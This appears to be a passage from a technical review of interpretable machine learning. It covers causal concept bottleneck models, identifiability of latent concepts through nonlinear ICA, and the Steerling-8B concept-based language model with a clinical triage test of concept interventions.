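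The second stage matters because data often don't show which way a link points. On samples from a known network of 17 links between proteins, the search found every link but could not determine the direction of any. The language model reduced the number of wrong links from 17 to 7, although its documents apparently included the paper that published this network. It helped less on three larger networks, where errors fell from 19 to 18 on one, fell from 13 to 10 on another, and stayed at 22 on the third.

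Given the graph, the model learns an encoder and the equations. Each concept is a weighted sum of its parents:

concept_i = Σ θ_ij(x) × parent_j

The weights θ depend on the input x, so every patient gets a different equation. This lets a simple sum approximate complicated relationships, and a user can read the weights behind any single prediction. The model can be used to answer questions about interventions, but De Felice and colleagues leave counterfactuals to future work.

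The table compares accuracy in per cent. The figures for Dominici's model are averages over all concepts and the label, while those for De Felice's model are for the label only. The lung-disease data are sampled from a textbook network, and the inputs are noisy encodings of the concepts.

| Model and data | Ordinary network | Standard bottleneck | With causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominici, faces | 79.6 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
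| Dominici, everyday images | 94.9 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| De Felice, faces | 75.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| De Felice, chest x-rays | 80.0 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| De Felice, lung disease, all concepts | 71.0 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| De Felice, lung disease, "smoker" only | 71.0 | 56.0 | 70.8 |

Adding the graph lowers accuracy little or not at all, but the last row shows why this is weak evidence that the graph is right. With "smoker" as the only concept, the standard bottleneck's accuracy falls to 56.0%, while De Felice's model stays at 70.8%. The difference must come from information about the input that reaches the prediction through the weights. De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function of the input, whatever its graph. It should therefore be about as accurate with a wrong graph as with the true one. They report similar accuracy with the learned and true graphs, and take this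 as a sign that the learned graph is good. On car-insurance data, accuracy was 66.4% with either graph, even though the learned one had 18 errors.

A correct arrow can also come with an implausible equation. In an example from De Felice and colleagues, the model gives a patient a 99% probability of lung cancer. The arrow from "tuberculosis or lung cancer" to breathlessness has a large negative weight, which outweighs the effect of bronchitis, so the model predicts no breathlessness. If the equation described the real mechanism, curing the cancer could make the patient breathless. De Felice and colleagues say they do not claim to identify the true equations.

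### Do corrections spread usefully?

Dominici and colleagues tested corrections to concepts on photographs of celebrities, after disturbing the inputs so that the models made more mistakes. In the model with a causal graph, seven corrections raised accuracy on the remaining variables by about 15 percentage points. Standard bottleneck and concept embedding models needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain. For the final label alone, three or four corrections in the causal model helped about as much as ten or eleven in the others. The causal model needed fewer corrections partly because its graph shows which concepts can affect the label.

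De Felice and colleagues likewise found that their model gained more from fewer corrections than flat models did. They also tested whether a graph can weaken a spurious correlation. They coloured handwritten digits so that every odd digit in training was green, then made the even digits green in the test. When they built the graph, the search algorithm found a link between colour and parity, and the language model deleted it. Every model, including theirs, learned the shortcut and failed at first. After a user corrected the predicted digit, their model named the parity correctly about 90% of the time, the largest improvement of any model. The graph helped only after that correction because the encoder still relied on colour.

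Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, address a difficulty that corrections raise. After a user confirms "smoker", the graph suggests that lung damage is likely, but the image may suggest otherwise. The exact answer would require knowing how the intervention changes the image, which is rarely possible. They combine the two sources instead:

combined probability ∝ (image's probability)^(1−α) × (graph's probability)^α

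If the image gives lung damage a probability of 20%, the graph gives 70% and α is 0.5, the result is 43%.

On ordinary test images, Chen and Zhao's model and five others, including De Felice's, performed similarly on most datasets. On images turned upside down, Chen and Zhao's model beat the next best by 23% after one correction on pairs of digits and by 24% after two corrections on faces. The encoder was nearly useless on these images, so information from the graph helped more. Chen and Zhao set α to 0.9 for the upside-down images, whereas 0.3 worked best on ordinary ones, so a user would need to know when to distrust the encoder. Chen and Zhao also supplied the graphs themselves, so these results do not show how well the method works with a graph learned from data.

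### Blocking an unfair influence

A causal graph lets a user block one concept's influence on a prediction by fixing a concept that lies between them. De Felice and colleagues tested this by adding two invented attributes, "qualified" and "should be hired", to the celebrity photographs. A biased manager considers people qualified if they are attractive, or if they wear both heavy makeup and lipstick. People should be hired if they are qualified and have a pointy nose, which the role requires. The researchers held "qualified" constant and measured how much switching "attractive" still changed the hiring prediction. The effect was zero in their model, but 12 to 22 percentage points in two standard bottlenecks and a stochastic one, because those models use "attractive" directly to predict hiring. On four datasets, Dominici and colleagues also found that blocking reduced the effect to zero in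 their model and left it almost unchanged in the others.

The zero follows from the architecture, because no calculation connects two concepts once a user fixes every variable on the path between them. But the test changed the concept scores, not the photographs. In De Felice's model, the weights in the hiring equation come from the photograph, and nothing prevents them from depending on attractiveness, so two applicants with identical concept scores could still get different predictions because of how they look. To rule that out, an auditor would have to edit the photographs and rerun the whole model.

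### When an arrow points the wrong way

In the smoking example, suppose the arrow ran from lung damage to smoking, and damage still caused breathlessness. Setting smoker to 0 would then leave damage at 0.9 and breathlessness at 0.8, so the model would predict that the patient would be just as breathless if he had never smoked. With the original graph, the same change lowered breathlessness to 0.32. Checking ordinary predictions would not reveal the error, because smoking and damage are equally correlated in both graphs.

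Dominici and colleagues tested versions of their model on drawings of squares and hearts. In these drawings, a heart on the right is large, a heart at the top is red, and the label is positive for objects that are both large and red. A version with a graph from a causal discovery algorithm recovered these rules and had an accuracy of 99.40%. A version that learned its own graph had an accuracy of 99.44%, but it reversed an arrow and predicted shape from size.

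Take a small blue square at the top right and ask what the label would be if it were a heart. By the rules extracted from the version with the discovered graph, the heart becomes large and red, so the label is positive. By those from the other version, it becomes red but stays small, so the label is negative. (The extracted rules leave out the exogenous terms, which can change individual predictions.)

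The same thing happened with faces, where nobody knows the true graph. One version of the model predicts "attractive" from "wearing lipstick", so adding lipstick to a face makes the model predict that the person is attractive. The other version reverses the arrow, so adding lipstick leaves "attractive" unchanged. Each result correctly describes its own model but doesn't show how lipstick affects people's judgments of a face. Users could easily think it does, because the variables have everyday names.

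Claims about the world require a causal model whose arrows and equations are both right. Bjøru and colleagues point out that exact counterfactuals need a fully specified causal model, which usually takes detailed expert knowledge to build and cannot be verified automatically. A partly specified model may give only a range for the answer.

### Distilling a black box into a causal model

An organisation may want causal explanations for a model it cannot afford to replace. Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, train a second model, a surrogate, to imitate the first. The graph comes from experts or a causal discovery algorithm, with the rule that the black box's score cannot cause a concept. From the input, the surrogate computes an exogenous value u for each concept, then works through the graph:

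concept_k = σ(b_k + logit(u_k) + Σ w_jk × logit(concept_j))

The sum runs over the concept's parents, σ turns a logit into a probability, and b_k is a constant. A similar equation without u predicts the black box's score. Training rewards accurate concepts and a close match to that score, and an optional term makes the exogenous values independent of one another. The arrows between concepts describe how they relate in the data, and only the arrows into the score describe the black box.

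To explain one prediction, Moreira and colleagues set a concept to present or absent and recompute the score. They call the change a total effect, but they describe keeping the other concepts fixed, which, taken literally, leaves out any influence that passes through those concepts. In the smoking example, the computed effect of smoking on breathlessness would be zero.

The surrogate was tested on a network that detects warblers and one that detects fraud in online purchases. Fidelity is 100% minus the average gap between the surrogate's score and the network's.

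| Surrogate | Fidelity, warblers | Fidelity, fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, same weights for every input | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Causal, weights vary by input | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Standard bottleneck | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Neural network without concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |

The version with varying weights beats even an unrestricted network because it receives the black box's score as an input, as Moreira and colleagues acknowledge. It can copy the answer it is supposed to explain, so its fidelity is poor evidence that its graph captures the black box's reasoning. The fixed-weight version doesn't have this advantage, but its 94.3% is less impressive than it looks because only about 13% of the birds are warblers. A surrogate that always output zero would score roughly 87% if the black box's average score is close to 13%.

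Dominici and colleagues object to surrogates in general, because two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose every fraudster in the data uses both a suspicious device and a suspicious email address, and honest customers use neither. A black box that uses only the device and a surrogate that uses only the email address would agree on every purchase. If a fraudster switched to an ordinary email address, only the surrogate's score would fall. Moreira and colleagues compared the two models only on unaltered inputs, where such a difference would not appear.

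## When do the data determine which concepts are found?

Two sets of concepts can fit the same images equally well. Suppose nobody has labelled any concepts, and a program has to work out from x-rays alone which properties vary between knees. It may find bone spurs and joint space narrowing, or it may find two blends of them that describe the x-rays just as well but mean nothing to a radiologist. The concepts are identifiable if the data and the assumptions rule out such blends.

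### Two factors and a rotation

Researchers call the hidden properties that generate the data factors. Take two invented factors, spur size z₁ and joint width z₂, each measured as a deviation from its average. They are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

r₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and r₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

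Each of these also follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and their covariance is

(variance of z₁ − variance of z₂)/2 = (1 − 1)/2 = 0

Here zero covariance means independence, so the new pair has exactly the same distribution as the old one. A program that generates x-rays from z₁ and z₂ can generate the same x-rays from r₁ and r₂ by rotating them back first. This works for any angle, so we can't tell which pair is right, however many x-rays we have.

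Other distributions do not solve the problem if the image can be any nonlinear function of the factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues cite a construction that takes any two variables and produces a function of both that is independent of the first. The brightness of a single pixel could therefore count as a concept if independence were the only criterion.

An auxiliary variable u can break the tie. Let u be the clinic, and suppose that spur sizes vary more among the second clinic's patients, with a variance of 4, while joint width varies as before. Among those patients, the covariance of r₁ and r₂ is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The original factors are independent at both clinics and the rotated ones only at the first, so a program that requires independence at both can reject the rotation. Some differences between clinics are no help:

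| What differs at the second clinic | Covariance of r₁ and r₂ there | Rules out the rotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of spur size is 4 | 1.5 | yes |
| Both variances are 4 | 0 | no |
| Average spur size is higher by 3 | 0 | no |

### Nonlinear ICA with an auxiliary variable

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the task of recovering independent factors from mixtures of them. In the version by Hyvärinen and colleagues, the data are x = f(z), where f is an unknown function that is smooth and invertible, and there are as many factors as observed variables. The factors are independent once u is known:

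log p(z | u) = q₁(z₁, u) + q₂(z₂, u) + … + q_n(z_n, u)

They may still correlate overall. For example, if u is the diagnosis, large spurs and narrow joints can occur together because both are more common in arthritis.

The demanding assumption is that u changes the factors in enough different ways. At any point, each value of u gives a list of 2n numbers, the slope and curvature of each factor's log density. There must be 2n + 1 values of u for which the 2n differences from the first list are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The theorem then guarantees that, with infinite data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method recovers every factor, though possibly in a different order and with an invertible function applied to each factor separately. For example, it could return the logarithm of spur size, but not a mixture of spur size and joint width.

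The method makes a second copy of the data in which u is shuffled, so that each x-ray is paired with a random clinic. It then trains a network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The network's output is a sum of n terms, each depending on u and a single feature of the x-ray. With unlimited data, the best output is log p(x | u) − log p(x). Under the assumptions, a sum of this form can equal that difference only if each feature depends on exactly one factor.

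This theorem does not cover the two-clinic example. When u changes only the variances of normal distributions, each slope changes in proportion to the corresponding curvature, so the differences cannot point in 2n independent directions. A second theorem applies to such cases, but it guarantees recovery only of weighted sums of z₁² and z₂².

Hyvärinen and colleagues also warn that some choices of u do not work, such as a variable computed from x. Suppose u is a severity grade equal to the spur score plus the narrowing score. Among knees with grade 4, a spur score of 3 then implies a narrowing score of 1. The two scores are completely dependent given u, even if they are independent overall. Grades that radiologists assign from the x-ray could have this problem.

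### The variational version

In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) removed the remaining mixture in most cases. In their version of the variational autoencoder, the encoder estimates the factors behind an image, and the distribution of those factors depends on u. The data can be noisy, and there can be far fewer factors than pixels.

Each factor must follow a distribution from an exponential family, a large group that includes the normal distribution, with k parameters that depend on u. With n factors, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u whose parameters differ in nk independent directions. For two factors with changing variances, k is 1 and the theorem requires three clinics. If the first two clinics have variances of (1, 1) and (4, 1), a third with (1, 4) would meet the requirement, but a third with (9, 1) would not, because joint width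 would have the same variance at all three. Two clinics were enough to rule out a rotation, but the theorem must also rule out every nonlinear distortion.

Under these conditions and some smoothness requirements, the model recovers the factors, though their order may differ and each may be transformed separately. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that this recovery is impossible for normally distributed factors when u changes only their averages. This exception matters because a disease may well make spurs larger on average without changing how much their size varies.

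The guarantee that training will find the right model assumes ideal conditions, which *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists: infinite data, an infinitely flexible generative model, an encoder that can represent the true distribution of the factors given the image, and training that finds the best solution. In simulations with five factors and 40 values of u, Khemakhem and colleagues recovered factors whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95, while three autoencoders that ignored u failed.

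They also showed that an earlier contrastive method, which trains a network to predict u from x, can fail on finite data. When one observed variable was enough to predict u, the network classified the data accurately without separating the factors. The variational method did not fail in this way. The contrastive method could have the same problem with knee x-rays, since a network can recognise the clinic from the equipment.

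A correction to the paper withdrew its proof for discrete data, so the theorem does not cover text made of tokens. Experiments suggest that identification is possible for discrete data too.

### Comparing classes

Requiring concepts such as spurs or wings to follow a normal distribution, or any other named family, is a strong assumption. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) avoids it by using differences between classes. In its two-class example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles have "shell" and "ocean".

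They prove that for any two classes, a model can separate the concepts unique to one class from all the concepts of the other. The learned factor for "shell" will not change with any of the shark's concepts. The factors for "predator" and "sleek body" will not change with "ocean" or "shell", but this comparison does not guarantee that they are separated from each other. A third class of animals that are predators without sleek bodies could help separate them.

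The proof assumes that an invertible function generates the images, that the concepts are independent given the class, and that the learned model has no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. It also assumes that the effects of the classes vary enough across the data. If the classes differ sufficiently, the model recovers every concept that depends on the class, although the concepts may be in a different order and each may be transformed. It also recovers which classes are linked to which concepts. Recovering concepts that are the same in every class, such as lighting, requires further conditions.

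The pairwise result is useful because it doesn't require every concept to meet the conditions for full recovery. Earlier theorems typically guarantee nothing if u varies even one factor too little, whereas Zheng and colleagues can still guarantee recovery of the concepts on which the classes differ.

### Which alternatives survive

Squires and Ravikumar found a common structure in such proofs. Any alternative set of concepts is related to the true one by a transformation, such as the rotation above. The alternative remains possible if the assumptions allow both the distribution of the transformed concepts and the function that generates the data from them. The concepts are identifiable if the only transformations that meet both conditions are harmless ones, such as reordering.

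In the example with one clinic, the rotation passes the first check because the factors stay normal and independent, and it passes the second because any invertible function is allowed. The rotation fails the first check once the clinic is known. A researcher could instead make the second check stricter, for example by allowing only linear functions, but a rotation would still pass if the factors are normally distributed.

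The theorem assumes that the concepts pass through an injective function, which never gives two different concept values the same result, and then through a measurement process shared by all candidate models, which produces the data. It also assumes that different distributions remain different after the measurement and that the distribution of the data is known exactly. The theorem reduces the task of proving that a method works to finding which transformations pass both checks. It does not complete that proof for any particular method, but it clarifies what a method such as a sparse autoencoder would have to assume for its concepts to be unique.

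Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, extend this framework to data with an auxiliary variable, which they call an attribute, and ask what a model can predict for attributes it has never seen. The attribute determines the distribution of the concepts, and the concepts generate the data. Their main tool is the attribute potential:

log p(concepts | attribute) − log p(concepts | reference attribute)

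If two models match the data for every observed attribute, their concepts differ only by a transformation that preserves all the observed potentials. The proof assumes the two-step structure above, a shared rule for how attributes change the concepts, and a positive probability density for almost every concept value under every attribute.

Suppose the x-rays come from patients with an old injury, patients with high body weight, and patients with neither, but no patients with both. If the potential for both is the sum of the separate potentials, up to a constant, then any two models that agree on the three observed groups must also agree on patients with both. If injury and weight reinforce each other in some unknown way, two models can fit all the data and still disagree about those patients. Yi and colleagues prove that two models' agreement extends to a new attribute exactly when the relation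 between their potentials does.

### How much data is enough

None of these guarantees gives a sample size. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gave the first analysis for the contrastive method with limited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* derives a faster rate, under which the required number of examples grows in proportion to

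(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε² × Δ)

where d is the number of factors, δ is the accepted probability of failure and ε is 1 minus the average correlation between true and recovered factors. Δ measures how much the distribution of the factors differs between the two most similar values of u. Doubling the number of factors roughly doubles the data required, and halving the error quadruples it.

The result assumes a smooth, invertible mixing function, networks of limited complexity, a well-behaved loss and a positive Δ. But a positive Δ is not enough to identify the factors. If both variances differ between two clinics by the same ratio, Δ is positive, but a rotation of the factors also fits the data from both clinics. The formula also contains unknown constants, so it shows how the amount of data required grows, but a hospital can't use it to calculate how many x-rays to collect.

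Simulations confirmed the predictions for the number of factors and for Δ, but not for the error. In theory, the error should be proportional to the sample size raised to the power −0.5. The best exponent in 15 configurations was −0.0014, so ten times as much data would cut the error by about 0.3%. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the difficulty of training neural networks.

It also presents a proof that no method could succeed with substantially less data. The proof sketch is unconvincing because it uses a set of problems that all share the same mixing function and differ only in the signs of some averages. A single encoder that inverts this function would solve all of them, and the error measure also ignores signs.

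### Do real concepts meet the conditions?

Zheng and colleagues argue that it is often natural to assume concepts are independent given the class. For example, "wings" and "feathers" are related but become independent once the animal is known to be a bird. This is plausible for broad classes but less so for the details that distinguish individuals. In species where males are brighter than females, a bright crown and a bright throat occur together even within one species. Adding sex to u would help, but age, season and lighting can create similar links.

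Two concepts also violate the condition when one causes the other, unless u accounts for the link. For example, smoking damages lungs at every clinic, so smoking and lung damage remain dependent when u is the clinic.

The variable u may also take too few values. For ten factors, the main theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues requires 21 values, but the arthritis grade that Koh and colleagues predicted has only four levels. Their bird dataset has 112 concepts and 200 species, and the theorem requires 225 values for 112 factors. Counting pose, lighting and everything else that affects a photograph would raise the requirement further.

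Most annotated concepts are also yes-or-no properties, while these nonlinear ICA theorems assume continuous factors with smooth densities. Several of the proofs require every value to be possible in every class, but a crow's wing, for example, is practically never white. Real concepts probably meet these conditions only approximately, and the exact theorems do not show how wrong the recovered factors would then be.

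### From a factor to a human concept

Even perfectly recovered factors are unlabeled, and people may have no names for them. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) distinguishes the factors that generate an image from the concepts a person uses to describe it. Most people don't understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but they notice that it is red. The useful vocabulary also depends on the audience, since "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor and meaningless to a patient.

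A learned factor counts as aligned with a concept if it depends on that concept alone and, on average, consistently rises or consistently falls as the concept increases. A score that is high for small and large spurs but low for medium ones depends only on spur size, but it is not aligned, because a user could not tell whether a high score meant a small spur or a large one. To name a factor, a person can change one concept at a time and see which factor responds.

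Some mixing is harmless. For example, if a model stores an object's position in rotated coordinates, a person can still understand them as position. Concepts can also cause each other. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so an aligned model's temperature and colour factors should both change, whereas painting the metal should change only the colour factor.

*GlanceNets* (2022), an earlier model by the same group, uses concept labels to encourage alignment. Its variational autoencoder has some factors that people can interpret and others that only help to reconstruct the image. A linear classifier receives only the interpretable factors. The method assumes that the interpretable concepts do not cause one another, although they may correlate through a common cause.

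Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on simple shapes, objects held by a robot arm and photographs of celebrities, using concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as accurate in 14. Labels for 1% of the images were enough for high alignment on the two artificial datasets, but both kinds of model performed poorly with so few labels on the celebrity photographs.

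Better alignment did not prevent leakage on unfamiliar images. In one test, the models learned scores for the handwritten digits 4 and 5, and a classifier then used those two scores to tell whether other digits were odd or even. Leakage, measured as twice the classifier's advantage over guessing, was about 28% for the bottleneck (64% accuracy) and about 2% for the GlanceNet. But the GlanceNet has a component that rejects images unlike its training data. It rejected about 85% of the test images, and the researchers substituted random answers for those. Without that component, the GlanceNet's leakage was around 30%.

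### A recovered factor may not be one the predictor uses

Even if a program recovers spur size perfectly from the x-rays of several clinics, a hospital's severity model could still base its grades on scanner marks, because the theorems concern how the x-rays arose and do not involve that model. Squires and Ravikumar apply their framework to a network's own activations, which links the concepts to the network but does not show that the network uses them.

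Changing a factor and rerunning the model can test this only if the factor is the right one. If the program had found r₁ and r₂ instead, raising r₁ by 1 and holding r₂ fixed would increase spur size by 0.71 and reduce joint width by 0.71. If someone had named r₁ "bone spur", a model that used only joint width would appear to respond to spurs.

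## Do concept bottlenecks work in large language models?

A language model has to choose between words such as "the" and "a", which no list of topics can settle. A concept bottleneck for text therefore needs thousands of concepts, whereas 112 can narrow a photograph of a bird down to a few species. People cannot annotate enough text for that many concepts, so the labels have to come from other models. The bottleneck also has to pass on grammar, spelling and all other information that the named concepts don't cover.

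Early versions avoided most of these difficulties by staying small. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to supply concepts for single tasks, such as judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews or sorting news stories into world, sport, business and technology. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck generative model, which added a channel for unnamed information alongside the named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model with about 8 billion parameters that combines such a channel with 33,732 labelled concepts.

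### Where the concepts come from

To build the list of concepts, Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. The language model Mistral Small tagged every chunk with short phrases for its subject, purpose and tone. The team clustered the 14 million distinct tags, and Mistral Small gave each cluster a name and a description. A smaller model trained on the results then labelled the whole training corpus. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts and medicine for 8%.

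In a blind test of 34 concepts, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words typical of each concept's text. The generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Mistral, again used as the rater, separately scored how well the labelling model's choices fitted particular passages. Those choices averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present".

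### How Steerling produces a token

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts from a block of 64 masked tokens, fills them in one at a time, beginning with the one it predicts most confidently, and then moves on to the next block. For each masked position the network computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model turns h directly into a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

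h = k̂ + û + ε

The known head computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each named concept and keeps the 32 highest. Every concept has a learned vector, and k̂ is the sum of the 32 vectors weighted by their activations. The unknown head produces û in the same way from 101,196 unlabeled concepts, but keeps the top 128. The residual ε is what remains. Because the final step is linear, each logit is exactly the sum of at most 160 concept contributions and one contribution from the residual.

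Steerling is not a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense, even though the arithmetic is exact. Adding the residual back restores h, so after training the split does not limit what the model can compute. Two positions with identical named concepts can still get different predictions. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a smaller model, but they kept it because accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, was about 0.31 without it and 0.36 with it.

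### The training losses

Training minimises the usual error in predicting masked tokens plus three further losses. The concept loss compares the known head's activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at those tokens. Activations of 0.5 and 0.4 at two tokens, for example, give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

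The reconstruction loss trains û to equal h minus the vectors of the concepts in the labels, and the independence loss penalises linear correlation between k̂ and û. Training also drops the residual at random, in 30% of cases by the later stages, to discourage the model from relying on it. Early in training, the true labels often replace the known head's output, which limits leakage. This replacement is phased out before training ends.

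Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that its scores track their concepts, because nearly every concept is absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its own test. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same probability, roughly 1 in 4,000, regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.0023.

A second measure is how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes match the concept's name. Mistral rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average. This measures only how a concept affects the output when it is active, so a concept could score well and still activate on the wrong passages.

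### How much the named concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept heads account for 87.6% of the output, or 89.3% after the model is tuned to follow instructions. To calculate these shares, they add the absolute contributions of the known and unknown heads to a token's logit, divide by that sum plus the residual's absolute contribution, and average over many predictions. Each share combines named and unnamed concepts, as three invented cases show.

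| Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +1 | +1 | 8 | 87.5% |
| +1 | +6 | +1 | 8 | 87.5% |
| +10 | −9 | +1 | 2 | 95% |

The reported share is the same in the first two cases, even though named concepts contribute three quarters of the logit in the first and an eighth in the second. In the third, the two heads nearly cancel each other out and the residual contributes half of the logit, but the reported share rises to 95%.

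Guide Labs publishes only the combined figure, so the named concepts' share could be anything up to about 88%. It is probably much smaller, because the unknown head supplies four of every five terms in the sum and is trained to capture everything the labels leave out. People can name the unknown head's concepts afterwards, but each name is a guess about what the concept detects, as with the units of a sparse autoencoder.

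The two heads can also carry the same information. Their overlap increased after instruction tuning, with the independence loss rising from 1.546 to 2.863, and even a loss of zero would rule out only linear relationships between them. The unknown head acts as a large side channel and has the same drawbacks for corrections as side channels in image models.

### Capability and steering

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, while six open models of similar size from 2023 to 2025 averaged 57.8%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The gap widened after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6% and five other models averaged 45.4% on a partly different set of tests.

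Because the models also differ in data and computation, these scores don't measure how much the concept heads reduce performance. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the heads and concluded that the reduction is small and does not grow with scale. Steerling's training used almost 250 times the computation of the largest budget in that comparison, so applying the conclusion to a model of its size is an extrapolation.

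To steer the model towards a concept, they add the concept's vector to the hidden states at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. This worked poorly at first. About a third of concepts never became active at any strength, and the text became less fluent. They link the failure to activate to rarer concepts. They therefore added four short training phases that inject a concept's vector at tokens labelled with that concept. One loss trains the known head to activate the concept, and another trains the output to favour words typical of the concept's text.

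In short trial runs, these phases raised the quality of steered text from 0.989 to 1.139 out of 2 and left benchmark scores almost unchanged. The next table gives the main results for 72 random concepts. Mistral gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
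|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before steering training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before steering training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After steering training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering gets more of the concept into the text than prompting does, but makes the text less fluent. Even after the extra training, steering's combined score only matches what prompting achieved before that training. Mistral is the judge, but it also tagged the original text and named the concepts, so its judgments may repeat mistakes in the labels.

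Guide Labs has released the base and instruction-tuned versions of Steerling. The company says it also offers the model through a platform called Clarity, which includes a tool for finding training text similar to an output.

### A clinical test

Making a model's text more medical is easier than correcting its medical answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing concepts could correct Steerling's mistakes in triage, the task of spotting patients who need urgent attention. The 400 short test cases were 200 written by a physician, 132 of them with a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, and 200 real messages from Medicaid patients, 12 of them with a hazard. Three physicians decided which cases were hazardous. The models answered in free text, and a program searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911".

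Without intervention, Steerling flagged 51 of the 144 hazards (35%). Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary language model, flagged 65 (45%). For each case, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 named concepts most associated with that type of hazard and overwrote their activations at every token. The table covers the physician-written cases, where Steerling had missed 85 hazards and flagged 47.

| Change to the concepts | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
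|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 (20%) | 25 (53%) |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from detected cases | 19 (22%) | 24 (51%) |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 (31%) | 29 (62%) |

Changing the relevant concepts introduced more errors than it corrected, and it did no better than changing random concepts (p = 0.84). Oddly, the first row, which the paper reports as the best result for hazard concepts, comes from switching those concepts off.

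Much of this could be chance. After the random change, Steerling flagged 44 of the 132 hazards, or a third. If it had answered every case at random at that rate, it would have corrected 33% of its misses and lost 67% of its detections, close to the 31% and 62% in the table. The baseline answers involved random sampling, and Basu and colleagues mention switching it off only for some of the Qwen experiments. Rerunning the unaltered model with a different random seed would show how many answers change by chance alone.

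Steerling also had little skill at the task to begin with, flagging 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. The paper cites Guide Labs' release of the base model, which had no instruction tuning, whereas the Qwen model did. Most of the 33,732 concepts have nothing to do with medicine, although the paper calls them all medical.

Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to sparsity. They found that 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01, and infer that the named concepts contribute almost nothing to the output. But the remaining 0.08% is about 27 concepts per case, close to the 32 that Steerling is designed to keep for each token. The average activation of the chosen hazard concepts is more informative. It was 0.053 in detected cases and 0.051 in missed ones, so it barely differed between detections and misses.

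### What the ordinary model shows

The comparison with Qwen suggests that the difficulty also arises without concept bottlenecks. A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an area under the ROC curve of 0.982, even though the model's answers flagged fewer than half of the hazards. A sparse autoencoder found 3,695 units associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to the levels typical of detected cases changed no outcomes.

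Adding the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards worked best. At high strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses but lost 4 of 65 detections. Basu and colleagues computed that difference from the same cases they tested it on, so the method may do worse on new cases.

The probe's score probably overstates how well Qwen's activations distinguish hazardous cases from harmless ones. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that detected only a case's source would score 0.83. The program that checked the answers also missed many warnings, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better set of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73% and Steerling's from 35% to 43%.

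Guide Labs' results are compatible with the clinical test because the two measured different things. Guide Labs added concept vectors to many layers and checked whether a topic appeared in open-ended text, as it had trained the model to do. Basu and colleagues overwrote scores at the bottleneck and checked whether a decision became correct. This is closer to the radiologist correcting the model about a bone spur, and such a correction works only if the decision depends on the named concepts.

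### Parity bottleneck layers

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) prevents information from bypassing the features in one part of the network, but does not name those features in advance. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In the paper's ParityTransformer, the MLP receives only a vector rebuilt from a small number of active features, so it cannot respond to anything those features leave out. The attention step has no such restriction.

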